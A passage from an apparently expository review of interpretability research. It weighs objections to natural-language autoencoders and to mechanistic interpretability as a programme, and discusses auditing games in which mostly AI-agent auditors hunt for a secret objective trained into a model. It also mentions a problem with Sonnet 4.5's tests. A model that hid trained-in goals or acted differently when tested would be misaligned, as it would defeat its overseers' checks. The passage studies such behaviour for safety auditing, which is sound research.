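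*The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes the stronger objection that work judged by a metric will crowd out work judged by the understanding it provides. It argues that NLAs fail on both counts, because nobody can trace a description to a part of the activation and the description may invent the thoughts that researchers want to monitor. The first point is a real limit on NLAs as explanations, but the objection understates their usefulness, since agents with an NLA found a cause that agents with an SAE missed.

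### Doubts about the whole programme

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that the original goal was ever realistic. They argue that a model of perhaps a terabyte may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Many complex systems are hard to explain in terms of their smallest parts; meteorologists, for example, do not forecast the weather by tracking molecules. They also point to years of effort with few practical results. They would rather start from high-level properties, such as the directions in activation space that correspond to honesty, and study how to measure and control them.

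The objection is strongest against attempts to explain everything a model does and weaker against explanations of single abilities. The curve that tracks line length in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, needs only six dimensions. Nanda, Engels and colleagues also consider near-complete reverse-engineering far out of reach, but they maintain that partial understanding has been useful. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability is probably dead.

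Working with high-level directions does not guarantee better results either. This approach exposed the problem with Sonnet 4.5's tests, but in AuditBench, steering the model towards honesty made the auditor less successful than ordinary conversation did. Researchers using either approach have to show on each task that it beats simpler methods.

The auditing studies provide the most direct evidence so far on usefulness, because the auditors had to discover something they did not know. Most of that evidence comes from AI agents acting as auditors, and the only game with human auditors had four teams. The studies provide much less evidence about causal accuracy, since an auditor can win with a tool whose account of the model is partly wrong. Auditors also look for only one secret, which leaves the rest of the model unexplained. The tools' benefits vary with how the secret was trained into the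 model and which layer an NLA reads. Auditors did not need access to activations when the documents were easy to search, and access to activations with an NLA was sometimes enough without the documents.
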